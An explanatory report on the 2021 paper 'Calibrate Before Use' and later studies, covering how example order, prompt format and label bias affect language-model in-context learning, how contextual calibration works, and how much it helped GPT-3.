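# Calibrate Before Use: how prompt order and label bias affect in-context learning, and whether key information belongs late in a prompt

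## What is in a prompt, and which of its parts can be moved?

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model to continue or answer. It can contain an instruction, solved examples of a task, documents to consult and a question. Changing the order of these parts can change the model's answer, even though a human reader would usually take the same meaning from them. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied how the accuracy of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, depends on the examples in its prompt, their order and the template that holds them. They also proposed a correction, contextual calibration, which uses a test input with no information to estimate which answers the model favours regardless of the question. Later researchers have revised that correction, and others have studied where important material should go in much longer prompts.

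### How a next-token predictor becomes a classifier

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-3's case). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Out of One, Many* (2022), which proposes GPT-3 as a tool for social science, gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is a likely next word and "bananas" an unlikely one. Replacing "come" with "eat" reverses that. To produce a longer text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

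The standard way to make such a model classify film reviews, for example, was fine-tuning, which meant collecting thousands of labelled reviews and adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) until it labelled them correctly. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 with in-context learning, in which the weights stay fixed and the prompt alone specifies the task. They distinguished prompts by the number of solved examples. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. A "4-shot" prompt has four examples. Many papers call the examples "demonstrations" or even "training examples", although no weights change.

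Zhao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-shot prompt for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The prompt ends where the third label would go. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "Good", "Mixed" and a line break, but the researchers look up only those of "Positive" and "Negative". These two are the label words. Each stands for one class, and its probability is that class's score. Since some probability has gone to other tokens, the two scores add up to less than one, so the researchers renormalise them by dividing each by their sum.

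Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.45 and "Negative" 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives renormalised probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so the classifier outputs Positive. Renormalising 0.0045 and 0.0015 would give the same result, which would hide the fact that the model put more than 99% of its probability on other tokens.

With two classes, the comparison reduces to one number, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Guo and Yuan (2026) call this number separation in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*. It is zero when the model favours neither word, and renormalising doesn't change it because the sum cancels out of the ratio. Label bias is a model's tendency to favour some answers regardless of the test input. A bias towards "Positive" shifts the separation towards "Positive" for every review,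 so a mildly unfavourable review can cross zero and be labelled "Positive".

All this is simplest when each label word is a single token, which depends on the model's vocabulary. Guo and Yuan point out that "toxic" can split into "to" and "xic", and a program that checks only the first token will then misread a correct answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the general procedure, which is to compute the log probability of each complete candidate answer given the prompt and choose the candidate with the highest value. For an answer of several tokens, the log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because an additional token can only lower the total. Brown and colleagues therefore compared the likelihood per token on most of their multiple-choice tasks. On three datasets they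 instead divided an answer's probability by its probability after "Answer:" alone, which discounts answers that are likely in any context and resembles contextual calibration.

### Format, examples and order

Zhao and colleagues divide a prompt into a format, a set of examples and a permutation, meaning the order of those examples. In the sentiment prompt, the format is the template "Input: ... Sentiment: ...", with slots for the reviews and the labels. The researchers wrote 14 more formats for the same kind of film review, and the label words vary with the format. One format imitates an encyclopedia page and uses "good" and "bad" as labels. In another, a friend asks whether the film deserves 0 or 5 stars, and the digits are the labels.

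The examples are the two reviews with their labels. Choosing them also determines, often by accident, how many examples of each label the prompt contains. "Subpar acting" comes before "Beautiful film", but the reverse order would be just as natural. Two examples can be ordered in two ways, four in 24 and eight in 40,320, so nobody who writes an 8-shot prompt by hand can try every order.

Order can make a difference because GPT-3 and most later language models process text from left to right. For each token, the model computes an internal representation, a long list of numbers, using attention, an operation that brings in information from other tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a mask sets the attention scores of all future tokens to minus infinity, which reduces their influence to zero. Without the mask, a model learning to predict "apple" after "The boy ate the"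 could copy the word from the training text. A token can therefore draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. In the sentiment prompt, "Subpar acting" comes first, so the model processes it without any information from "Beautiful film", but it can use the first review and its label when it processes "Beautiful film". Swapping the two examples changes both representations, and therefore the information that the test input draws from them. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) adds that later tokens can use information from earlier representations but cannot update them. The last token of the prompt can attend to everything before it in either order, but the order changes how much information the earlier parts could take from each other. Encoders such as BERT, by contrast, attend in both directions, and the diffusion models that Guo and Yuan study fill in masked positions over several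 steps.

### Four things that can stand early or late

Advice to "put the important part last" can refer to different changes to a prompt. The smallest is to move one example within the list. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, define order sensitivity as the variation in accuracy from permuting a fixed set of examples, and selection sensitivity as the variation from exchanging the examples while the order stays fixed. Two sets with different examples have no obvious shared order, so they first sort every set in a standard way, for classification tasks by label and then alphabetically, and apply the same shuffles to each sorted set. Ten sets and ten shuffles give a grid of 100 accuracies. The spread within a set measures the effect of order, and the spread across sets under one shuffle measures the effect of selection.

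One can also move the whole block of examples without changing the order within it. Chat models complicate this because their input usually has two parts: a system prompt, which holds general instructions, and a user message, which holds the request. GPT-3 had no such division. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) put the instruction and examples in the system prompt and the query in the user message for ChatGPT and Llama 2, but gave GPT-3 the examples and query together. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) test the block at the start and end of both the system prompt and the user message, keeping the examples and their order the same. Moving the block to the end of the user message also changes its position relative to the query, which then comes before the examples.

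Many prompts contain no solved examples, and the part that can be moved is a document. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search system had picked as relevant but that did not answer the question. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to the beginning, middle or end of the collection and kept the question after all the passages.

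Finally, the question or instruction can move while the material stays put. *LongReason* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test of reasoning over long texts, splits each problem into a background context and a final inquiry, so the inquiry can go before or after the context. For multiple-choice problems, Ok and Lee compare the order context, question, options with the order question, options, context. The question can also move when there is no document. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) reports multiple-choice tests both with the question before the answer options and with the options before the question. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the documents.

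Evidence about one of these moves does not necessarily apply to another, because the moves have different effects in a left-to-right model. If two examples in the sentiment prompt trade places, the test review still comes after both, so the model can use both when it processes the review. If a question moves from the end of a long document to its beginning, the model can use the question when it processes the document, but can no longer use the document when it processes the question. Moving the passage with the answer among its distractors leaves the question where it was. The distances also differ, since a 4-shot sentiment prompt may be a few dozen tokens long, while 30 passages of up to 100 tokens each can put about 3,000 tokens between the first passage and the question.

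The experiments also measure different things, although both papers use the term "recency bias". Zhao and colleagues use it for a tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. They describe two other biases, towards answers that are frequent among the examples and towards answers whose words are common in the pre-training text. Liu and colleagues use "recency bias" for better use of information near the end of the prompt. A model can have either without the other. For example, a model that output "Negative" for every review whenever the last example was negative would have a very strong recency bias in Zhao and colleagues' sense, but it would make no use of the test review, which comes even later in the prompt. A model that answers best from the last of 30 passages may also have no preference among label words.

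### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The kind of model an experiment used matters almost as much as the part of the prompt it moved. The Olmo 3 family of open models, from the Allen Institute for AI, includes all the main kinds, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how one is developed from another. A base model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. GPT-3, as Brown and colleagues introduced it, is a base model. Newer base models are less purely so. For example, the Olmo team deliberately mixed some instruction data and reasoning traces into a late stage of base training.

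An instruction-tuned model, often called a "chat model", has been further trained on requests with suitable responses, on preferences between responses, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. It answers a request directly, whereas a reasoning model is trained in similar stages to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. The distinction depends partly on how a model is used. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suppresses the reasoning of Olmo's reasoning models by starting the response with an empty thinking section, and Leviathan and colleagues test each model with and without a request to think step by step.

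For a base model, the label word is the next token after the prompt, so the scoring method from the sentiment example works unchanged. An instruction-tuned model may begin its reply with "The sentiment is", in which case the first token reveals little about the label, so researchers often take the answer from the finished text instead. Ling and colleagues, for instance, take the first character after the phrase "the answer is". A reasoning model can write hundreds or thousands of tokens between the prompt and the answer. These tokens can draw on every part of the prompt, and they separate the end of the prompt from the answer.

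### Two meanings of "calibration"

In most machine learning literature, calibration means statistical calibration, a property of a model's confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition: of the answers to which a model assigns a probability of 80%, 80% should be correct. A common measure of failure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

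Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" in a sense closer to zeroing a weighing scale, which should read zero when nothing is on it. Their contextual calibration takes the probabilities that the model gives for an empty or meaningless test input and rescales its outputs so that it gives every answer equal probability on that input. They state that this goal is distinct from statistical calibration. A model could meet it and still be badly overconfident, for example by giving 99% to one label or the other on every real review while being right only 80% of the time.

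The two goals can even conflict. If 70% of the reviews a website receives are favourable, a model that gives "Positive" a probability of 70% for a blank review has made a statistically well-calibrated guess. Contextual calibration would treat that 70% as bias and rescale the output until the blank review scored 50%.

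## What did the 2021 study find about example order and prompt format?

Zhao and colleagues posted "Calibrate Before Use" in February 2021 and published it at ICML, a machine learning conference, later that year. They first measured how much GPT-3's accuracy changed when they altered one part of the prompt at a time. They attributed the variation to three biases towards particular answers, and this diagnosis led to contextual calibration. The models are now several generations old, so the numbers below are mainly of historical interest, but later papers still cite them, sometimes to support claims the experiments did not test.

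### The models and the tasks

The researchers used GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and three versions of its successor, GPT-3, which they list as having 2.7, 13 and 175 billion. The two smaller GPT-3 sizes are doubtful. OpenAI offered its models as Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci without stating their sizes, and a thread on its forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, shows that some researchers took Ada to have 2.7 billion parameters and Curie 13 billion. EleutherAI, an open research group, ran the four models on standard tests and compared their scores with those in the original GPT-3 paper. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Ada got 51.6%, closer to the 54.3% of the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 than to the 67.1% of the 2.7-billion one. Curie's scores were closest to those of the 6.7-billion model. If Zhao and colleagues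 made the same assumption about sizes, their "2.7B" model was about an eighth as large as its label suggests. This report uses their labels below.

Six of the datasets are classification tasks. SST-2 consists of film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable. AGNews has news articles on four topics, and DBPedia has short encyclopedia-style texts in 14 categories, such as artist, village and film. In TREC, the model identifies which of six types of answer a question needs, such as a number or a location. In CB and RTE, it judges whether a statement follows from a passage.

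The other tasks require the model to generate an answer. LAMA tests factual knowledge with unfinished sentences such as "Obama was born in", where the answer is always a single token. In slot filling, the model copies a detail from a sentence, such as the airline in a flight request or the director in a question about a film. Only an exact match counts as correct.

### How far accuracy moved

In their main test of order, Zhao and colleagues drew ten random sets of four SST-2 examples and ran the 2.7B model on every permutation of each set, 240 prompts in all, with the format fixed. Reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best results then known. Order mattered as much as the choice of examples, and sometimes more. This surprised the researchers because the order of examples gets little attention in ordinary training.

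The order of just two examples had a large effect on accuracy. One example was a review calling a Disney sequel "fairly lame", labelled Negative, and the other was a review recommending a quiet independent film, labelled Positive. The 2.7B model got 88.5% of the test reviews right when the negative review came first, but 51.3% when the positive review did.

The format experiments used the same film reviews with 15 templates. Some templates ask a direct question ("Positive Review?", answered Yes or No), and in one the reviewer continues with "I liked" or "I hated". The paper plots ten of them, each with several sets of four examples. Some formats had higher average accuracy than others, but accuracy varied widely between example sets in every one. The label words also varied between formats, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the other wording.

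The researchers also report that the variance persisted with up to 16 examples and in larger models. The evidence for larger models comes from a different experiment, which used five random sets of examples per task, each in one arbitrary order. The table gives mean accuracy in percent before any correction, with the standard deviation across the five sets.

| Dataset | 2.7B, 0-shot | 2.7B, 1-shot | 2.7B, 4-shot | 175B, 0-shot | 175B, 1-shot | 175B, 4-shot |
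|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 44.7 | 33.0 ± 5.1 | 43.3 ± 8.3 | 43.9 | 62.1 ± 6.3 | 61.0 ± 10.9 |
| TREC | 31.0 | 24.3 ± 6.4 | 25.8 ± 11.5 | 47.4 | 57.7 ± 6.0 | 60.2 ± 7.6 |
| CB | 44.6 | 33.8 ± 16.6 | 43.5 ± 11.9 | 30.4 | 50.9 ± 6.7 | 45.2 ± 19.4 |
| RTE | 44.8 | 49.6 ± 2.9 | 44.0 ± 1.4 | 57.8 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 58.7 ± 11.9 |
| SST-2 | 57.2 | 67.3 ± 7.9 | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 71.6 | 93.3 ± 2.8 | 93.6 ± 3.3 |
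| DBPedia | 36.0 | 25.9 ± 4.4 | 61.0 ± 12.8 | 22.0 | 79.3 ± 3.0 | 84.6 ± 5.8 |

With four examples, the spread was larger in the 175B model on three datasets (AGNews, CB and RTE) and smaller on the other three. On SST-2, the source of the swing from 54.3% to 93.4%, the spread fell from 10.2 points to 3.3. So the largest model was still unstable on some tasks, but these results don't show that reordering four film reviews could take it from near chance to near the best known results. They also mix the effect of order with that of selection, since every set had different examples. Li and colleagues have since separated the two in models up to GPT-5 and found effects of similar size.

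More examples did not reliably help either. On SST-2, the 2.7B model's mean accuracy fell from 67.3% with one example to 54.0% with eight, and on TREC the 175B model went from 60.2% with four to 45.6% with eight. GPT-2 was unstable as well. With one DBPedia example it averaged 33.6%, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, against 64.3% with none. (GPT-2's LAMA results are identical to those of the 2.7B GPT-3 in every figure, which is probably a copying error, so they add no evidence.)

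### Majority label bias

The first of the three biases is a preference for answers that are frequent among the examples. To measure it, the researchers wrote 4-shot SST-2 prompts with different mixtures of positive and negative examples and counted how often the 2.7B model answered Positive on a balanced test set. When one class was more common in the prompt, the model heavily favoured that class. Random selection often produces this kind of imbalance. If each of four examples is equally likely to have either label, only 6 of the 16 possible label sequences contain two of each.

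LAMA has no fixed classes, so the bias takes the form of copying. With four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of the 2.7B model's answers repeated one of the example answers, although one of these was correct for only 24.7% of the questions. At least a quarter of the model's answers were therefore incorrect copies.

Zhao and colleagues also use this bias to explain why accuracy often drops when a prompt goes from no examples to one. They found that the model often repeated the single example's class. In the table, however, accuracy drops only for the 2.7B model, on AGNews, TREC, CB and DBPedia, while the 175B model improves on all six datasets. The paper's text names SST-2 as one of the four drops, but its figures show a rise on SST-2 and a fall on CB. 1-shot results also can't distinguish this bias from a preference for late answers, because the only label in the prompt is both the most frequent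 and the last.

Later studies have found majority label bias in other kinds of models. *BiasICL* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on diagnosing malignant skin lesions and collapsed lungs. As the researchers raised the share of examples with a positive diagnosis, keeping the number of examples constant, the models' rate of positive diagnoses also rose, mostly in a nearly straight line. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, found that the majority class had a weaker effect on larger and instruction-tuned versions.

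### Recency bias

Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect of example order to recency bias, a tendency to favour answers that appear late in the prompt. A majority of one label cannot explain the effect, since reordering the examples leaves the number of each label unchanged. With the order P P N N (two positive examples, then two negative), the 2.7B model heavily favoured Negative. With P P P N, nearly 90% of its predictions were Negative, although three of the four examples were positive.

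This is enough to push accuracy close to chance. If a model answers Negative for 90% of the reviews when only half are negative, it can be right on at most 60% of them (the 50% that are negative plus the 10% it calls Positive). The pair of reviews above fits this pattern. The order ending with the Negative label scored 51.3%, about what a model would get by answering Negative nearly every time, though the paper does not give the predictions for that pair.

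The LAMA results can be compared across all four example positions. For each example, the researchers counted how often the model's answer matched the example's answer, then subtracted how often it should have matched. They called the difference overprediction.

| Example whose answer the model repeated | Model's rate | Correct rate | Overprediction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 |
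| Second | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 |
| Third | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 |
| Fourth | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 |

The raw repetition rates peaked at the third answer, which was also correct most often. The trend is clearer relative to the correct rate. The model gave the first answer about 1.7 times as often as it was correct, and the fourth 2.5 times as often. The four rates add up to 97.2%, although only 50.2% of answers were repetitions, presumably because a repeated answer counted once for each example in the prompt that shared it. The rates are averages over three sets of examples, so the small difference between the first and second positions probably means little.

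Later studies have looked for the same bias toward late labels in other models. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) tested Llama and GPT-J, two open model families, on prompts whose last two examples shared a label and on the same prompts with the order reversed. It reports results in line with those of Zhao and colleagues. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which includes experiments on the small open model Qwen3-4B, reordering twelve examples left the average margin between answers unchanged, but on half the prompts the margin moved by more than one nat (a factor of about 2.7 in the odds). Some of the model's components respond more strongly to late examples, and 24 others, which the paper calls "brakes", cancel this effect. When the researchers disabled the brakes, the model favored whichever label came last, which shows that a model can have this bias internally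 without showing it in its average output.

### Common token bias

The third bias is that GPT-3 favoured words common in its pre-training text, whatever examples the prompt contained. On LAMA it often answered with a familiar name such as "America" when the correct answer was a rare one. The same preference affected label words in classification. All 14 DBPedia categories have equal numbers of texts, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

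To test this across all the categories, the researchers compared how often the model predicted each label with how common the label word is in Google Ngrams, a database of word frequencies. The correlation was 0.67, so word frequency accounts for a little under half of the variation in prediction rates (0.67 squared is 0.45). The prompts contained no examples (0-shot), so neither the majority label nor the last example could have influenced the predictions. This is moderate evidence, because there were only 14 data points and Google Ngrams is only a proxy for GPT-3's pre-training text. Word frequency may help explain why changing the label words from "Positive" and "Negative" to "good" and "bad" could change the results. It cannot explain the effect of order, because moving an example does not change the label words.

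### Why the biases look like a shift

These biases come from the examples, their order and the label words, which stay the same for every test input. If they favour "Positive", they should favour it by roughly the same amount for every review, good or bad. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the three biases together typically produce a simple shift in the model's output distribution.

*Calibrate Before Use* gives an example with one SST-2 prompt and 25 random test reviews. GPT-3 often gave "Positive" a high probability even when the review was unfavourable, so the usual rule of answering Positive whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 produced many false positives. Favourable reviews still tended to score higher than unfavourable ones, and raising the threshold to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy on the validation set.

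For example, an unfavourable review with a score of 0.60 counts as Positive under the old threshold of 0.5 but Negative under the new threshold of 0.68. In terms of separation (the log ratio of the two probabilities), these thresholds are 0 and ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. The new rule therefore has the same effect as subtracting about 0.75 from every review's separation without changing the order of the reviews.

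For this prompt, at least, the model's scores could be used to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, but the decision threshold was in the wrong place. If the prompt had instead left both kinds of review scattered over the same range of scores, moving the threshold would not have helped. The illustration covers only one prompt, though, and finding the value 0.68 required labelled reviews, which someone writing a few-shot prompt usually lacks. Contextual calibration tries to estimate the shift without them.

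*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) adopts the same reading in an experiment where a Llama model judges whether another model's answers are acceptable. The researchers varied only the balance of Yes and No among the judge's examples. They treat majority label bias as a shift in the prior probability of the two label words, which directly affects the share of answers the judge accepts.

### Repeating late answers and using late information

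The bias towards answers that appear late in the prompt helps only when the correct answer matches the last label. It lowers accuracy on a balanced test because it is unrelated to the test input. This finding does not support the advice to put important facts or instructions last.

The experiments could not have tested the advice to put key information late in a prompt. The test input came at the end of every prompt. In slot filling, the detail to copy was in the test sentence itself, so it was always late. On LAMA, the model had to supply the fact from what it had learned in training. No task had necessary information that appeared early in some prompts and late in others. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023) ran an experiment of that kind in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*. They hid one relevant biography among many irrelevant ones and found that models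 generally answered better when it was near the end, an effect they also call "recency bias".

Because one term is used for two effects, citations have confused them, sometimes even getting the direction wrong. Cobbina and Zhou write that the finding of Zhao and colleagues on example order "was also supported by" work showing that ChatGPT favours labels listed earlier. That work, *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), used zero-shot prompts, which contain no solved examples to reorder, and instead changed the order of the candidate labels listed in the question. Both studies show that order matters, but Zhao and colleagues found a bias towards answers that appear late in the prompt, while Wang, Cai and colleagues found a bias towards options listed early.

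The *Salamandra Technical Report* also follows Zhao and colleagues in testing for biases, but it measures recency as a preference for the last option in zero-shot multiple-choice questions. All the Salamandra models favoured the first option. Even with option A excluded, they chose B more often than D, which the report calls another primacy bias. This does not contradict the 2021 result, which concerned the order of solved examples, not answer options.

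*In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) presents its results as confirming the 2021 recency bias. The researchers put 100 examples from CB into 4-shot prompts for OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, and estimated each example's influence in each position. The size of the influence grew by about 2 percentage points from the first position to the last, where the spread was also widest. Late examples therefore had a larger effect, whether helpful or harmful. This is compatible with the model favoring those examples' labels, but influence estimates don't show which answers it gave.

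The two effects can produce the same score. *SMMILE* (2025), a test of in-context learning on medical questions with images, includes 69 problems in which at least one example has the same answer as the question. The researchers controlled the position of those examples. Accuracy was up to 47 percentage points lower when the first example had the matching answer than when the match came later, and it was higher when the last example had the matching answer than when the match came earlier. They conclude that models do better when the most relevant examples come last. But "relevant" here means having the correct answer, so a model that copied the last answer without looking at the image would also get every question right when the match came last. Telling the two explanations apart would require late examples that help with the problem but have a different answer.

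## How does contextual calibration work, and how much did it help?

The threshold of 0.68 that gave 94% accuracy on film reviews was set using labelled reviews, whereas contextual calibration estimates a threshold from the prompt alone. Zhao and colleagues treat any preference the model shows for one label when given a content-free input, such as "N/A", as bias, and correct its answers to real reviews for that bias.

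### The procedure

The starting point is a prompt that has its format and examples and lacks only the test input.

1. Run the prompt with three content-free inputs in turn: "N/A", the word "MASK" in square brackets (the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in) and the empty string.
2. Each time, look up the probabilities of the label words and renormalise them. The average over the three runs is a list with one number per label, called p_cf.
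3. Run the prompt with a real test input and renormalise its label probabilities in the same way. This list is p.
4. Divide each entry of p by the matching entry of p_cf and choose the label with the largest result.

In matrix notation, the procedure is

```
q = softmax(Wp + b),  with W = diag(p_cf)^-1 and b = 0
```

The diagonal of W holds 1/p_cf for each label and its other entries are zero, so Wp is the list of quotients from step 4. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. It keeps their order, so skipping it doesn't change which label is chosen. If p equals p_cf, every quotient is 1 and all the labels tie, which is the aim of the method.

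The general formula comes from statistical calibration, where researchers learn W and b from labelled data. They usually apply the formula to logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. OpenAI's interface gave Zhao and colleagues only probabilities, so they applied it to those. They also kept W diagonal so that the method could cover GPT-3's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, for which a full matrix would need 2.5 billion entries.

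Calibration adds three runs per prompt, since a program can store p_cf and reuse it for every test input. Changing an example, the order or the wording changes the model's bias, so the program then has to repeat the three runs. A system that picks fresh examples for every test input would need three extra runs each time.

### A worked example

With the two-shot prompt from the first section ("Subpar acting", then "Beautiful film"), GPT-3 gives Positive a probability of 61.8% when the test input is "N/A". To keep the arithmetic simple, we can take p_cf from this input alone and suppose that a real review scores 60% Positive with the same prompt.

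| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Test review (p) | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Content-free input (p_cf) | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Quotient (p / p_cf) | 0.971 | 1.047 |

Calibration changes the answer from Positive to Negative. The review made Positive slightly less likely than "N/A" did, and the method treats this as evidence that the review is unfavourable.

If p now stands for the probability of Positive, the calibrated answer is Positive when p/0.618 is greater than (1 − p)/0.382, which simplifies to p > 0.618. With two labels, contextual calibration therefore moves the threshold from 0.5 to the probability of Positive for the content-free input. On a logarithmic scale, dividing by p_cf means subtracting log p_cf, so the separation of every review falls by ln(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48. This review goes from 0.41 to −0.08. With more than two labels, the same holds for each pair.

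The calibrated numbers are good for choosing a label but not for judging confidence. Suppose a prompt has no bias, so p_cf is 0.5 for both labels, and the model gives Positive a probability of 100%. Dividing by p_cf gives 2 and 0, which softmax turns into 88% and 12%, even though there was no bias to correct.

### Subtracting instead of dividing

For tasks where the model writes its answer, such as LAMA and slot filling, p covers the whole vocabulary instead of a few label words. Zhao and colleagues calibrate only the first token of the answer, because they found it largely determines the rest. For instance, once the model has written "american" as an airline's name, "airlines" is very likely to follow. On LAMA they also tried content-free inputs that fit the task, such as "N/A was born in".

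For these tasks they got higher accuracy by setting W to the identity matrix and b to −p_cf, which subtracts p_cf from p. Division worked better for classification. (One version of the paper sets W to zero, which must be a slip, since every test input would then get the same answer.)

*Calibrate Before Use* doesn't explain the difference, but very small probabilities are a likely cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common word has a probability of 0.05 for the content-free input and 0.6 for the real one, while a rare word rises from 0.000001 to 0.001. Division gives the common word a score of 12 and the rare word 1,000, so the rare word wins despite its probability of only 0.001. Subtraction gives them 0.55 and about 0.001, so the common word wins. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, some rare word will often have a large quotient by chance.

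Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) describe the two variants geometrically in *Batch Calibration*. On a plot of one label's probability against the other's, the uncalibrated boundary between the two answers is a diagonal line through the origin. Division rotates this line around the origin, and subtraction shifts it sideways. But when the two probabilities add up to one, both variants put the threshold at the content-free score, so their predictions are always identical.

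### Equally likely answers

Calibration assumes that every label is equally likely before the model has seen the test input. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) makes this assumption explicit with Bayes' rule. A model's probability for a label depends on how well the review fits the label and on the model's prior, which is the probability it gives the label before seeing the review. If only the prior is wrong, one can correct the model's probability by multiplying it by the label's true frequency and dividing by the prior. Contextual calibration uses p_cf as an estimate of the prior and leaves out the true frequency, which makes no difference if all labels are equally common.

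Classes often aren't equally common. On the website from the first section, 70% of reviews are favourable. Adjusting for that gives the review in the worked example a score of 0.600 × 0.70/0.618, or 0.68, for Positive and 0.400 × 0.30/0.382, or 0.31, for Negative. The answer is Positive again, and the right threshold is about 0.41. Calibrating towards equal frequencies would move the threshold in the wrong direction, from 0.5 to 0.618. SST-2 and DBPedia have equal numbers of each class, so they suit the method. Someone sorting real reviews may not know the true frequencies, and four examples are too few to estimate them.

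Calibration also relies on the model ranking the reviews well. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* tests this on SST-2, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 4-shot prompts with various label mixtures and orders. The chance that a random favourable review scored higher than a random unfavourable one (AUROC), which does not depend on the threshold, was typically above 95%. The F1 score, which does depend on it, hardly reached 0.8 on average and varied much more between prompts. So on this dataset, at least, changing the examples and their order mostly moved the threshold and left the ranking intact, as Zhao and colleagues had inferred from a single prompt.

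### Results on GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues tested calibration on the same example sets behind the uncalibrated scores in the previous section, without balancing the labels within each set. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after calibration, with the standard deviation across the five sets.

| Dataset | 2.7B, 0-shot | 2.7B, 4-shot | 175B, 0-shot | 175B, 4-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 44.7 → 63.2 | 43.3 ± 8.3 → 71.1 ± 8.5 | 43.9 → 73.9 | 61.0 ± 10.9 → 85.9 ± 1.3 |
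| TREC | 31.0 → 38.8 | 25.8 ± 11.5 → 38.6 ± 13.2 | 47.4 → 57.4 | 60.2 ± 7.6 → 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| CB | 44.6 → 50.0 | 43.5 ± 11.9 → 54.2 ± 4.7 | 30.4 → 48.2 | 45.2 ± 19.4 → 60.7 ± 6.7 |
| RTE | 44.8 → 49.5 | 44.0 ± 1.4 → 54.5 ± 4.7 | 57.8 → 57.8 | 58.7 ± 11.9 → 60.4 ± 8.1 |
| SST-2 | 57.2 → 71.4 | 59.1 ± 10.2 → 79.9 ± 7.8 | 71.6 → 75.8 | 93.6 ± 3.3 → 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| DBPedia | 36.0 → 38.7 | 61.0 ± 12.8 → 66.0 ± 7.5 | 22.0 → 59.7 | 84.6 ± 5.8 → 86.9 ± 4.0 |
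| LAMA | 14.0 → 22.7 | 35.8 ± 3.8 → 37.4 ± 3.4 | 23.5 → 30.1 | 62.0 ± 2.4 → 61.8 ± 2.9 |

Contextual calibration raised mean accuracy in 75 of 88 comparisons, including the 1-shot and 8-shot prompts and the slot-filling tasks. It made no difference in four and lowered accuracy in nine. Most of the losses were under one point. The largest was 2.4 points, for the 13B model identifying departure dates in flight requests with one example, where accuracy was already 97.9% before calibration.

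The gains were very uneven. With four examples, calibration raised average accuracy over the six classification datasets by 14.6 points for the 2.7B model and 9.1 for the 175B model. Most of the larger model's gain came from AGNews and CB. SST-2 was already at 93.6%, so it had little room for improvement. The 175B model had much more room to improve on RTE, but calibration changed its accuracy by less than two points at any number of examples, and slightly lowered it with one and with eight, so the threshold was apparently not the main problem there. The 2.7B model gained up to 10.5 points on RTE, but this only took it from below 50% to about 55%, which is still close to guessing on a task with two answers.

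For written answers, calibration helped most when the prompt had few examples. With one example, the 2.7B model's accuracy on departure dates rose from 42.3% to 65.6%, and the 13B model's accuracy on film directors rose from 58.6% to 72.8%. With eight examples, the gains on both film tasks were at most 0.1 points. On LAMA, calibration raised the 175B model's accuracy by 6.6 points with no examples, but changed it by at most 0.2 points in either direction when the prompt included examples.

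Zhao and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 30.0% absolute" (percentage points) in the abstract. This matches the 175B model's 0-shot gain on AGNews, but on DBPedia the same model gained 37.7 points with no examples, and the 2.7B model gained 35.7 points with one. The abstract's lower figure may come from an earlier draft.

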